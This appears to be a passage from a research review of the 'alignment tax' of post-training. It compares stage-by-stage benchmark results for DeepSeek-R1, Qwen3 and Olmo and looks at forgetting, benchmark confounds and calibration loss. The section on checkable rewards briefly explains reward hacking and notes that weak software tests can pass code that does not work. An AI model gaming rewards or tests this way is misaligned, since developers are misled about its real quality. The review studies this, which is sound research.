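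Whether a training stage appears to help or hurt can depend on how much space the model has for its answer. In *Limite 1B* (2026), preference tuning lowered the score on the February 2026 HMMT, a school mathematics competition, by 2.3 points when the context was limited to 64,000 tokens, but raised it by 7.7 points when the limit was 128,000. The first round of reinforcement learning raised the score by 10.6 points at the shorter limit and lowered it by 2.0 at the longer one. A likely reason is that preference tuning lengthened the model's reasoning, so the shorter limit cut off more answers, and reinforcement learning then made the reasoning fit. Other settings also differed between the two sets of tests, so the limit may not explain all of the change.

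### DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek's base model, without supervised fine-tuning or a learned reward. Automatic checks rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, an alignment tax of −62.3 points. Other models had some influence on the base model, since its pretraining text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

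R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, produced text that was hard to read, and followed instructions poorly. The researchers therefore trained the released model, R1, in four stages. They fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, fine-tuned on a broader mixture that included writing, and finished with reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general requests.

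| Test | R1-Zero | R1, first fine-tuning | R1, reasoning RL | R1, second fine-tuning | R1, final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

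Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points and the AlpacaEval score by less than 6. It also lowered the score on ArenaHard, another chat test, from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard but only 1.7 on the AIME. That stage was the first to use learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, so they are the most likely source of the chat gains.

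The preference rewards seem to have done little harm, but the table could be hiding some. They were used only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, and the automatic checks on mathematics and code, which continued throughout, could have made up for any damage.

R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 percent against 88.1) and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (71.5 against 75.8). The preference rewards can't explain either gap, because both gaps were slightly larger before the final stage of training began. Guo and colleagues found that a different reward, for keeping the reasoning in a single language, slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. That loss is an alignment tax in the original sense.

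Here too, a language model supplied the helpfulness preferences. DeepSeek's V3 model judged each pair of answers four times, with their order shuffled, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. Human annotators contributed mainly through the supervised data, for tasks that had no reliable reward.

### The trade that Qwen3's developers accepted

In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a loss in performance for a model whose reward did include human preferences. They first trained the model, Qwen3-32B, with reinforcement learning on reasoning. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to answer with or without written reasoning, and ended with reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task. The scores below are for answers with reasoning.

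| Test | After reasoning RL | After supervised fine-tuning | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

The last two stages together lowered the model's scores by 2.4 points on the AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, but raised them by 12 points in following instructions and 7 on Arena-Hard. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skill on hard problems, and write that they accepted the loss to make it more versatile.

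Human feedback can account for only part of the loss. Most of the drop on the AIME came from supervised fine-tuning. The general stage accounts for the other 0.5 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance on 30 problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Its 1.5-point drop on LiveCodeBench is better evidence of a loss. But that stage combined automatic checks, a model that graded answers against a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences, any of which could have caused the drop. The loss appears only when the model reasons in writing. When it answered directly, the general stage raised the AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and left LiveCodeBench almost unchanged.

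Reinforcement learning isn't always the best way to improve a model's ability. Yang and colleagues at Alibaba compared two ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0 percent on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent. Training the model to match a larger model's probabilities on the smaller model's answers raised it to 74.4 percent and took about a tenth of the computing time.

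### Why checkable rewards can go further

R1-Zero trained on automatic checks for 10,400 steps, while R1 used preference rewards for 400 steps. Guo and colleagues kept the preference training short because longer training led to reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good.

The risk comes from the errors in a learned reward. Write the score as

r = q + e

where q is an answer's real quality and e is the reward model's error, both measured from their averages. Training favours answers with a high r, and these tend to have a high e as well. If q and e are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. In this mild case more training still helps, but at half the apparent rate. Real reward models do worse because training eventually produces answers unlike any they learned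 from, where the errors can be much larger.

Once an answer is right, a correctness check gives no extra reward for changing it, so developers can move on to harder problems with little fear that the score will stop measuring what they intended.

The Olmo experiments fit this account. Ettinger and colleagues found that chat and logic scores peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then stalled or fell. Their verifiable-reward training was still improving the model when they ran out of computing power after 2,300 steps. They had removed the KL penalty from this training and did not see the model over-optimise.

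But an automatic check is reliable only for the property it tests. When the Olmo team trained a model only on precise instructions, such as writing a required number of paragraphs, its instruction-following scores rose but its chat scores fell. Adding chat to the training mixture, with a language model as grader, prevented the drop. Weak software tests can also reward code that passes them without working properly.

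These limits explain where developers now place human feedback. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage recipe that starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, code and instructions, then three stages of training with tools. Human-feedback training comes last and covers the qualities of open-ended answers that no program can verify.

### Does human feedback have a negative tax?

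Some alignment researchers argue that human-feedback training has a negative tax. They point out that the released GPT-4 is both more useful and better behaved than its base model, and that the leading laboratories adopted the method because it made their products competitive. They also cite Anthropic's gains in models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They think researchers should look for more alignment methods that also make models more useful.

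Critics reply that the method teaches a model both to answer questions, which makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous, and to decline dangerous requests, which makes it safer but slightly less useful to the person asking. Suppose training for helpfulness adds 10 points on some test and training for harmlessness removes 2. The whole method then has a tax of −8, a gain of 8 points, but a developer could gain 2 more by leaving out the harmlessness training.

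Another objection is that if a laboratory could gain more ability by spending the same money on something else, alignment sacrifices some ability even when scores rise. Defenders accept that trade-offs remain, but argue that a good technique can make a model both more capable and better aligned than it would otherwise have been.

Both sides can be right, since they compare the trained model with different alternatives. Human feedback often has a negative tax relative to the base model, but it may have a positive one relative to a model trained only to be helpful. The second comparison matters more for the incentive to skip safety training. The crowdworkers' preference for Anthropic's helpful-only models supports the critics, though it doesn't show how the models score on tests.

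The open reports don't settle the question. Preference tuning raised the average score of all three sizes of Tülu but lowered their safety scores, from 93.1 to 87.2 in the smallest. This suggests that the gains came from training on something other than harmlessness. But longer reinforcement learning raised the safety score of Olmo's reasoning model from 68.8 to 83.6 while its mathematics also improved, so safety and ability can improve together. Neither project isolated the effect of its safety data in these comparisons.

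### How far human feedback has turned from cost to benefit

"Reversal" is a fair description of post-training as a whole, and of preference tuning in several open recipes, but it overstates what happened to human feedback. People already preferred InstructGPT's answers in 2022, so the benefit in conversation is not new, but the accompanying loss in test scores seems to have shrunk. Human-feedback training without pretraining text lowered the largest InstructGPT model's score on SQuADv2 by 17.8 points. The final training stage of Qwen3-32B, which included a reward from human preferences, lowered scores by at most 1.5 points on the knowledge, mathematics and code tests that its developers reported for that stage. The models and tests are too different to show why the loss shrank, and other rewards in Qwen3-32B's final stage may have masked part of the loss from human feedback.

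There is much less evidence that human judgements now make models better at mathematics or programming. In the open projects, those gains came from automatic checks and other models' answers or evaluations. Companies that pay mathematicians and programmers to compare answers may get more from human feedback than these projects suggest. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, one with experts' labels and the other with a stronger model's labels.

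## Do the tests or their averages hide a loss?

Standard test scores do hide some losses. After post-training, a model can lose its correct answers to a tenth of the questions and still have almost the same average score, because it gains correct answers to about as many others. A loss can also go unseen if no test covers the task, or if developers test the base model and the trained model in different ways. But some answers counted as lost are correct and only in an unexpected format, so a simple count overstates the damage.

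### Which tasks the tests cover

The tests that first showed the alignment tax resembled only a small part of what OpenAI's customers did with its models. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort a set of prompts by type. Open-ended writing, such as stories, made up 45.6 percent and brainstorming 11.2 percent. Classification and question answering together made up about 18 percent. Answering questions from a supplied passage, which is what SQuADv2 and DROP test, made up 2.6 percent.

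A loss on those tests therefore mattered little to most customers. For the same reason, a good score on them is weak evidence about performance on other tasks. For stories and brainstorming, OpenAI relied on contractors' preferences between answers, which can't reveal the loss of an ability that the prompts didn't call for. The prompts, mostly written for an earlier version of InstructGPT, were also skewed towards tasks that suited the new models. OpenAI notes that people didn't often send instructions like these to ordinary GPT-3. The figures may include very few customers who gave GPT-3 worked examples and had it translate or continue a text.

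Developers have since replaced most of the tests. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert, who was first author on *Tülu 3*, divides the tests of post-trained models into four periods.

| Period | Main focus | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Chat and basic knowledge | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, MMLU |
| 2023–24 | A broader set of skills | MATH, HumanEval, IFEval, DROP |
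| 2024–26 | Hard reasoning and tool use | GPQA Diamond, AIME, LiveCodeBench |
| Most recent | Professional work by agents | Terminal-Bench, GDPval, APEX |

Lambert argues that the popular tests of any period reflect what developers were training for at the time. If so, the choice of tests favours post-training, because developers have mostly stopped measuring the skills they no longer train for. Developers also have an innocent reason to replace tests. Once the best models score 90 to 95 percent on a test, most of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

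It is hard to say whether InstructGPT's original losses are gone, because the tests that showed them have largely fallen out of use. SQuADv2, HellaSwag and French-to-English translation appear in none of Lambert's lists, and DROP appears only among the tests for *Tülu 3*. The *Tülu 3* scores begin after supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI published GPT-4's only for the base model, so neither set allows a full before-and-after comparison.

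*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest substitute for HellaSwag results. It compares base models with versions that the same developers post-trained to follow instructions, using a group of language tests that includes HellaSwag. The post-trained version did worse in all nine pairs. The net loss was 0.3 to 2.3 points for five general-purpose models and 2.1 to 10.4 points for four coding models. Several of the smaller differences are within the noise, and the base models had the benefit of worked examples. Still, nine results in the same direction suggest that a small loss on this kind of test persists. It is still unclear whether there is also a loss on translation and SQuADv2.

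The newest tests make before-and-after comparisons even harder. An agent test runs the model inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and manages what it can see. On one environment of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one that people had built by hand. On Terminal-Bench 2, giving GPT-5.2 three to five times as long raised its score by 6 to 15 points. A base model usually hasn't learned to work in a harness, so a low score would be weak evidence about its abilities. Without a meaningful score from before fine-tuning, nobody can calculate an alignment tax on these tasks.

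### Different prompts for base and trained models

Developers usually test a base model differently from its post-trained version, even on the same benchmark. They give the base model several worked examples, traditionally five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They may then compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers instead of having it write one. The post-trained model normally gets no examples. It writes out its reasoning, and a program extracts the final answer. According to Lambert, many developers still mixed prompts with and without examples in mid-2024, but testing post-trained models without examples was standard by early 2025.

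Of these differences, the examples help the base model and written reasoning helps the post-trained model. Some of that second benefit has nothing to do with post-training, because written reasoning also raised base models' mathematics scores. Extracting the answer can lower either model's score. Lambert cites a case in which a format mismatch lowered a model's score from 60 percent to nearly 0.

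Harmon and colleagues tried to treat the models alike. They had nearly all of them reason before answering and gave the base models examples only to teach the answer format. But on MMLU, only the post-trained models reasoned before answering. The measured gains on MMLU's mathematics questions therefore probably include some benefit that the base models would also have gotten from writing out their work.

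A base model's score is an unreliable baseline for measuring the effect of post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that base models pretrained with more compute sometimes scored lower than ones pretrained with less, while the best scores among post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute. Part of this contrast is statistical, since the best scores from many models form a smoother curve than individual scores do. The contrast would also arise if base models differed in how well they handled the test format and post-training removed most of that difference. A model whose base version handled the format badly would then gain a lot from post-training even if it had learned nothing new about the subject.

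A fairer comparison would try several prompts on each model, with and without examples and written reasoning, and compare the best results. This takes more computation but would come closer to measuring ability. It would also repeat each test, because scores vary between runs. During the development of Olmo 3, researchers ran tests three times on each of 14 models. The standard deviation between runs was 0.22 points on MMLU and 0.25 on MATH, but 0.88 on IFEval and 1.48 on GPQA. A loss of one point would stand out on MMLU and MATH but could easily go unnoticed on GPQA.

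### Training on the test task

A model can also improve at the format of a test without learning more about its subject. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. Around that time, some developers had begun adding instructions and answers to pretraining text, or choosing the text by its effect on test scores. The researchers call such practices training on the test task. They give newer models practice that older ones lacked, though this isn't cheating, because the model need not see any test questions.

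To correct the comparison, the researchers gave every model the same practice. They fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before the MMLU test, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models then had no statistically significant lead on either test. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned older models alone, which gave them a lead over older models that had not been fine-tuned this way. This lead was about as large as the newer models' original one, and fine-tuning both groups further removed it.

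A second experiment shows that the practice taught newer models to answer lettered multiple-choice questions. Researchers can score a question such as "What is the capital of France?" by comparing the probabilities a model gives to "Paris", "Lyon" and the other answers as continuations, or by listing the answers as A to D and having the model pick a letter. A small base model may give "Paris" the highest probability and still pick A every time, because it hasn't learned what the letters are for. On HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored continuations, but a large one when they listed the options with letters. On MMLU, which normally uses letters, the lead disappeared when they scored continuations instead.

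For MMLU, this is strong evidence that the newer models were mainly better at multiple-choice questions. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, because solving 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the format. Equal scores afterwards therefore don't prove that the models were equally good before. Some of the newer models' advantage also seems real. On MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems, the same correction reduced their lead but left it statistically significant.

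Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared newer models with older ones, not base models with their own post-trained versions, although they report similar results for 36 instruction and chat models. Given their finding, part of the rise in multiple-choice scores after post-training probably comes from practice with the format, which could offset a loss of knowledge in the same score. The starting point has also changed since 2022. A base model that saw many instructions during pretraining has in effect had some of its post-training early. If that exposure weakened another ability, the base model's score already reflects the loss, so comparing scores before and after post-training can't reveal it.

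Actual test questions in the training data are a more familiar problem. *Tülu 3* reports finding TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and MATH problems in NuminaMath, a mathematics training set. Preference tuning on UltraFeedback could therefore raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more truthful in general. Zhang and colleagues, however, found no clear evidence of inflated scores among frontier models on the 2025 AIME. Outsiders can rarely settle such questions for commercial models. According to Lambert, laboratories try to raise their scores on about 50 chosen tests, and none discloses which public tests it left out of that effort.

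### Gains and losses that cancel out

GPT-4's average exam score barely changed during post-training, but a stable average can hide lost answers if the model gains others. Harmon and colleagues therefore checked every question before and after training. They define forgetting as the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right. They argue that averages are a poor way to measure knowledge because facts aren't interchangeable, so knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

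Guessing complicates the count. On a multiple-choice test, a model may guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. A random pick is wrong k − 1 times as often as it is right, so at accuracy a, the share of lucky guesses is

(1 − a) / (k − 1)

To estimate the losses that come from chance, they multiply the lucky guesses before training by the error rate after it:

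(1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on a test of 1,000 four-option questions both before and after training, but loses 60 correct answers and gains 60 others. Its 200 wrong answers before training imply about 67 lucky guesses. With an error rate of 20 percent after training, about 13 of those 67 would become errors by chance. Subtracting this 1.3 percent from the raw forgetting of 6 percent leaves 4.7 percent. The same calculation applies to the gains, so the model has apparently swapped 47 pieces of knowledge for 47 others while its average stayed at 80 percent.

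This correction may be too small. It treats the questions a model guesses on after training as unrelated to the ones it guessed on before, but they will often be the same questions. In the example, the model guessed on 267 questions before training, getting 67 right and 200 wrong. If it guessed at random on the same 267 both times, about 50 would go from right to wrong with no change in its knowledge, leaving only about 10 real losses out of 60.

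That is close to a worst case, because real models tend to repeat their mistakes. The study's comparison for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, gives a rough idea of the noise, because the model seems to have changed very little during its extra reinforcement learning. After the correction, it had still lost 1.3 percent of answers and gained 1.4 percent. Weaker models guess more, so their figures probably contain more noise.

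### Where models lost and gained answers

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public tests that they divided into almost 100 parts. The table shows three of these. Two are ordinary instruction-following models, and the third, QwQ, is a reasoning model that Alibaba trained from the same base as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The figures are percentages of all the questions in a category, corrected for guessing.

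| Category | Llama 3.1 8B, lost | Llama 3.1 8B, gained | Qwen 2.5 32B, lost | Qwen 2.5 32B, gained | QwQ 32B, lost | QwQ 32B, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 13.8 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
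| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| All categories | 10.8 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 10.3 |

Llama lost 10.8 percent of answers in post-training, about a fifth of its earlier knowledge by the same estimate, even though its overall accuracy rose by 0.6 points. The larger Qwen lost less, and QwQ lost still less while gaining more. Across the four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the loss fell modestly with size, from 8.5 percent at 3 billion parameters to 6.7 percent at 32 billion.

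All three models gained most in mathematics and lost most in culture and knowledge. This is weak evidence that they traded facts for reasoning, because the category names are broader than the tests. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and the other about recommending films. "Knowledge" combines two parts of MMLU with a reading test and an object-counting task. History, law, politics and similar subjects are in the liberal arts category, where gains and losses were fairly even. If post-training were broadly erasing factual knowledge, large losses should have appeared there too.

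*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* describes the forgetting from instruction tuning as low to moderate in the full paper, but as minimal in the abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. "Minimal" fits QwQ better than it fits Llama.

Reasoning training had less predictable effects on models that could already follow instructions. With small sets of examples, the 32-billion-parameter models lost between 2.6 and 3.9 percent of answers and gained about 6 percent. With large sets, the results ranged from OpenThinker2, which lost 2.9 percent and gained 5.3 percent, to the mathematics model OpenMath2, which lost 28.8 percent and gained 4.2 percent. Narrow training data seemed to do more harm than a broad mixture, but the models differed in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

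Averaging the weights from before and after training, which Lin and colleagues had found effective, didn't reliably help when Harmon and colleagues tried it on three models with 7 billion parameters. One improved slightly. The coding model got worse even with a small share of the earlier weights. The third, OpenThinker3, often repeated words or phrases without ever reaching an answer. Lin and colleagues had averaged models from just before and just after preference training, whose weights may be closer together. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights in their pairs had drifted too far apart, and note that other researchers often merge eight or more models instead of two.

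### Changes that accuracy doesn't measure

A model can keep its accuracy and still become less useful. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) apply the term "forgetting" to any systematic change that makes a model worse to use. After further training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 0.4 percent higher on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, and 0.7 percent higher on IFEval, which tests instruction following. But its multilingual robustness, a measure of how well its abilities hold up in other languages, fell by 16.4 percent. Someone who ran only the first two tests would have missed this loss. The percentages are relative, so a 16.4 percent fall would take a score of 80 to about 67.

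CapTrack is a set of about 14,500 test items from 30 existing benchmarks, in three groups. The first covers what a model can do when people prompt it well, including knowledge, reasoning and handling reworded questions. The second covers what it does by default, such as how readily it answers and at what length. The third covers how reliably it follows instructions, for example by keeping to an output format, calling software tools correctly or remembering a commitment from earlier in a conversation. Two models with the same average could differ greatly in the third group, and a business that connects a model to its other software would notice the difference at once.

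Thede and colleagues trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal and medical data. The models declined more in robustness, default behaviour and consistency over several turns of conversation than in knowledge. The declines did not vary consistently with model size. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest declines. Preference tuning caused smaller ones, and when it followed supervised fine-tuning it reversed part of the earlier decline. This agrees with the evidence that imitation causes more forgetting than other methods, although the two kinds of training also used different data. The supervised set had 60,000 examples, half of them legal or medical, and the preference set had 126,000, 40 percent of them legal or medical.

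A decline on CapTrack isn't always a loss. The legal Qwen model also became 4.3 percent less verbose, which many lawyers would welcome, and the researchers say that whether a change is harmful depends on the application. All seven models could follow instructions at the start, so the study measures what companies risk when they adapt a finished model. The tax from a model's first post-training could look different.

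### A large loss on a single task

A broad average can hide a severe loss on one task. If a model drops 30 points on one of 30 tests and stays level on the rest, its average falls by one point. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, documented a loss of about this size on one task. Yuan applied preference tuning to Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on questions about company filings. The tuning used a variant of DPO that also trained the model to keep imitating the preferred answers. Yuan ran it eight times with different random seeds and tested three tasks, with 160 items each.

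| Task | Required output | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Three details from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | 0.55 |
| JSON | A structured call to a software tool | 98.75% | 95.23% | 3.52 |
| Routing | One of five labels for a request | 93.75% | 63.59% | 30.16 |

The average tax for the three tasks is 11.4 points, but this is not representative of any of them. Before the final experiment, Yuan had decided to count a skill as preserved only if the data could rule out a change of more than 5 points. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen because a study is too small. Extraction passed, but JSON narrowly failed because the plausible range for its loss extended to 5.31 points. Routing failed in all eight runs, with final accuracy between 48.8 and 76.9 percent.

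Yuan suggests that a task suffers more when its output is less like the answers that the preference data rewarded. In 447 of the 647 pairs, the preferred answer was an analysis of roughly 200 words, while routing requires only a label such as SIMPLE_QUERY. But extraction hardly changed, even though it also requires short, structured output and had no examples in the preference data. Familiar content may have protected it, since at least 81 of its 160 items involved the same company and filing section as a preference pair. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

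The study supports only the conclusion that preference tuning can leave one skill intact and badly damage another in the same model. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because the model was small, the training adjusted only 0.034 percent of its parameters, and a language model had written the preferred and rejected analyses. Yuan also didn't test a version without the imitation term, so the damage may not come from the preferences alone.

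### Lost knowledge and failed elicitation

When a model gets a question wrong that it used to get right, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but fail to give the answer in the form the test requires. Harmon and colleagues say that their measure of forgetting doesn't distinguish between these cases. Their measure of gains likewise doesn't separate new knowledge from better use of existing knowledge, and they attribute much of the gains to the latter.

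Some of the largest losses in their study look like failed elicitation. Two Nemotron models trained to reason about code lost 17.7 percent of answers (the smaller model) and 14.9 percent (the larger), but they often placed the answer inside Python code, where the scoring program could miss it. Another coding model replied with the number instead of the letter when the options were numbers. Qwen's coding models, which had received extra pretraining on code, seemed to forget a great deal when the researchers prompted them like chatbots, but most of that loss disappeared when the prompt included worked examples.

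Yuan nearly reported a collapse in extraction accuracy that hadn't happened. Under exact matching, accuracy fell from more than 97 percent at the start of training to 61.6 percent partway through. Most of the apparent errors were differences such as "Item 1" instead of "1". When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8 percent.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure by making the question easier to answer without giving away the answer. They can accept equivalent wordings, add worked examples or sample several replies. They can also fine-tune the model briefly on other questions in the same format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. If the model then answers correctly, it still had the knowledge. If it doesn't, the knowledge may be gone, although a better prompt could still produce the right answer. The difference matters to developers because a format problem is usually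 easy to fix, but a customer whose software reads the model's output automatically has a failure in either case until someone fixes it.

Format errors explain only part of the loss in Yuan's routing task. At the end of training, 10.6 percent of the replies didn't begin with one of the five valid labels. Midway through training, many of the invalid replies were invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Forcing the model to choose a valid label could have recovered at most those 10.6 points. In another 25.8 percent of cases, the model chose a valid label that was wrong, compared with at most 6.25 percent before training. More lenient scoring would not recover those answers, though worked examples in the prompt might correct some of them.

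## Did the cost move into calibration?

Post-training often makes a language model overconfident, even when its accuracy barely changes. Ordinary test scores don't measure this, because they depend only on whether each answer is right. The loss of calibration is large in some models, but it didn't simply replace the older loss in test scores. Some models had both losses, and OpenAI saw an early sign of models growing more certain in the same project that revealed the alignment tax.

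### Measuring calibration

Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent are correct. On multiple-choice tests, researchers usually take the model's confidence to be the probability it assigns to the option it chose. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

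Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 45 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.45. If the model also gives 100 answers at 60 percent confidence and gets 60 right, the second bin has no gap, and the ECE for all 200 answers is 0.225.

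A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that gives every answer 70 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time has an ECE of 0, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers often also report AUROC, which is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

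### Early signs in InstructGPT and GPT-4

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT models were more certain of their outputs on tests for social bias. One of these, Winogender, tests for gender bias with pairs of sentences. The researchers measured entropy, which is 1 when a model assigns both sentences the same probability and 0 when it assigns all the probability to one. The average was 0.735 for GPT-3 and 0.618 after human-feedback training. If every pair had the same entropy, the probability would have shifted from a 79–21 split between the two sentences to an 85–15 split.

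With pretraining text mixed into the reinforcement learning, the entropy was 0.737, almost the same as GPT-3's. Mixing in this text, which restored most of the lost test scores, therefore seems to have prevented the drop in entropy too. The drop without it shows that the model became more certain, but not that it became less well calibrated, because entropy doesn't compare certainty with accuracy.

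OpenAI made that comparison for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a knowledge test. The base model had an ECE of 0.007, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average. Post-training raised the ECE to 0.074, though it hardly changed GPT-4's average exam score.

OpenAI counted the probability of every option, not just the chosen one, which tends to produce smaller errors. For example, a model that answers four-option questions with full confidence and is right 60 percent of the time has an ECE of 0.40 on its chosen answers. Counting all four options lowers the ECE to 0.20, because the low probabilities on the rejected options are nearly correct. GPT-4's error is therefore not directly comparable with the larger figures that later researchers reported for open models.

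### Open models before and after post-training

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base models with the same developers' post-trained versions. It used MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Base accuracy (%) | Post-trained accuracy (%) | Base ECE | Post-trained ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
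| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, never by more than 3 points, but calibration became much worse in all seven. The post-trained Gemma-3-12B got only 40 percent of the questions right, and if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93 percent. Hu and colleagues saw the same inflated confidence on GPQA's science questions. The Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40 percent to over 90 percent, while the 12B model's accuracy fell from 34.7 to 33.6 percent.

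Hu and colleagues suggest that the loss is an inherent side effect of current post-training. But its size varies a lot between developers. Llama-3.1-8B, which they also tested, gained 5 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, while its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports even wider differences on HellaSwag, with an ECE of 0.357 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.016 for GLM-4 9B. Post-training evidently doesn't have to do as much damage as it did in Gemma.

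### Recovering calibration by averaging weights

Hu and colleagues recovered much of the lost calibration by averaging the weights of the base and post-trained models, as Lin and colleagues had done to recover test scores. Hu's group mostly used a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, though plain averaging gave similar results. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with different shares of the post-trained weights. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and IFEval is the instruction-following test.

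| Share of post-trained weights | BBH accuracy (%) | BBH ECE | GPQA accuracy (%) | GPQA ECE | IFEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 46.5 | 0.025 | 31.5 | 0.058 | 7.8 |
| 70% | 50.5 | 0.058 | 33.0 | 0.065 | 28.8 |
| 90% | 51.0 | 0.074 | 32.4 | 0.080 | 39.2 |
| 100% (post-trained) | 50.7 | 0.198 | 29.1 | 0.320 | 73.0 |

With 90 percent post-trained weights, the model kept its gain on BBH and had less than half the calibration error of the fully post-trained model. With 70 percent, it was more accurate on GPQA than either original model and almost as well calibrated as the base. Hu and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration need not conflict, which seems right for these two tests.

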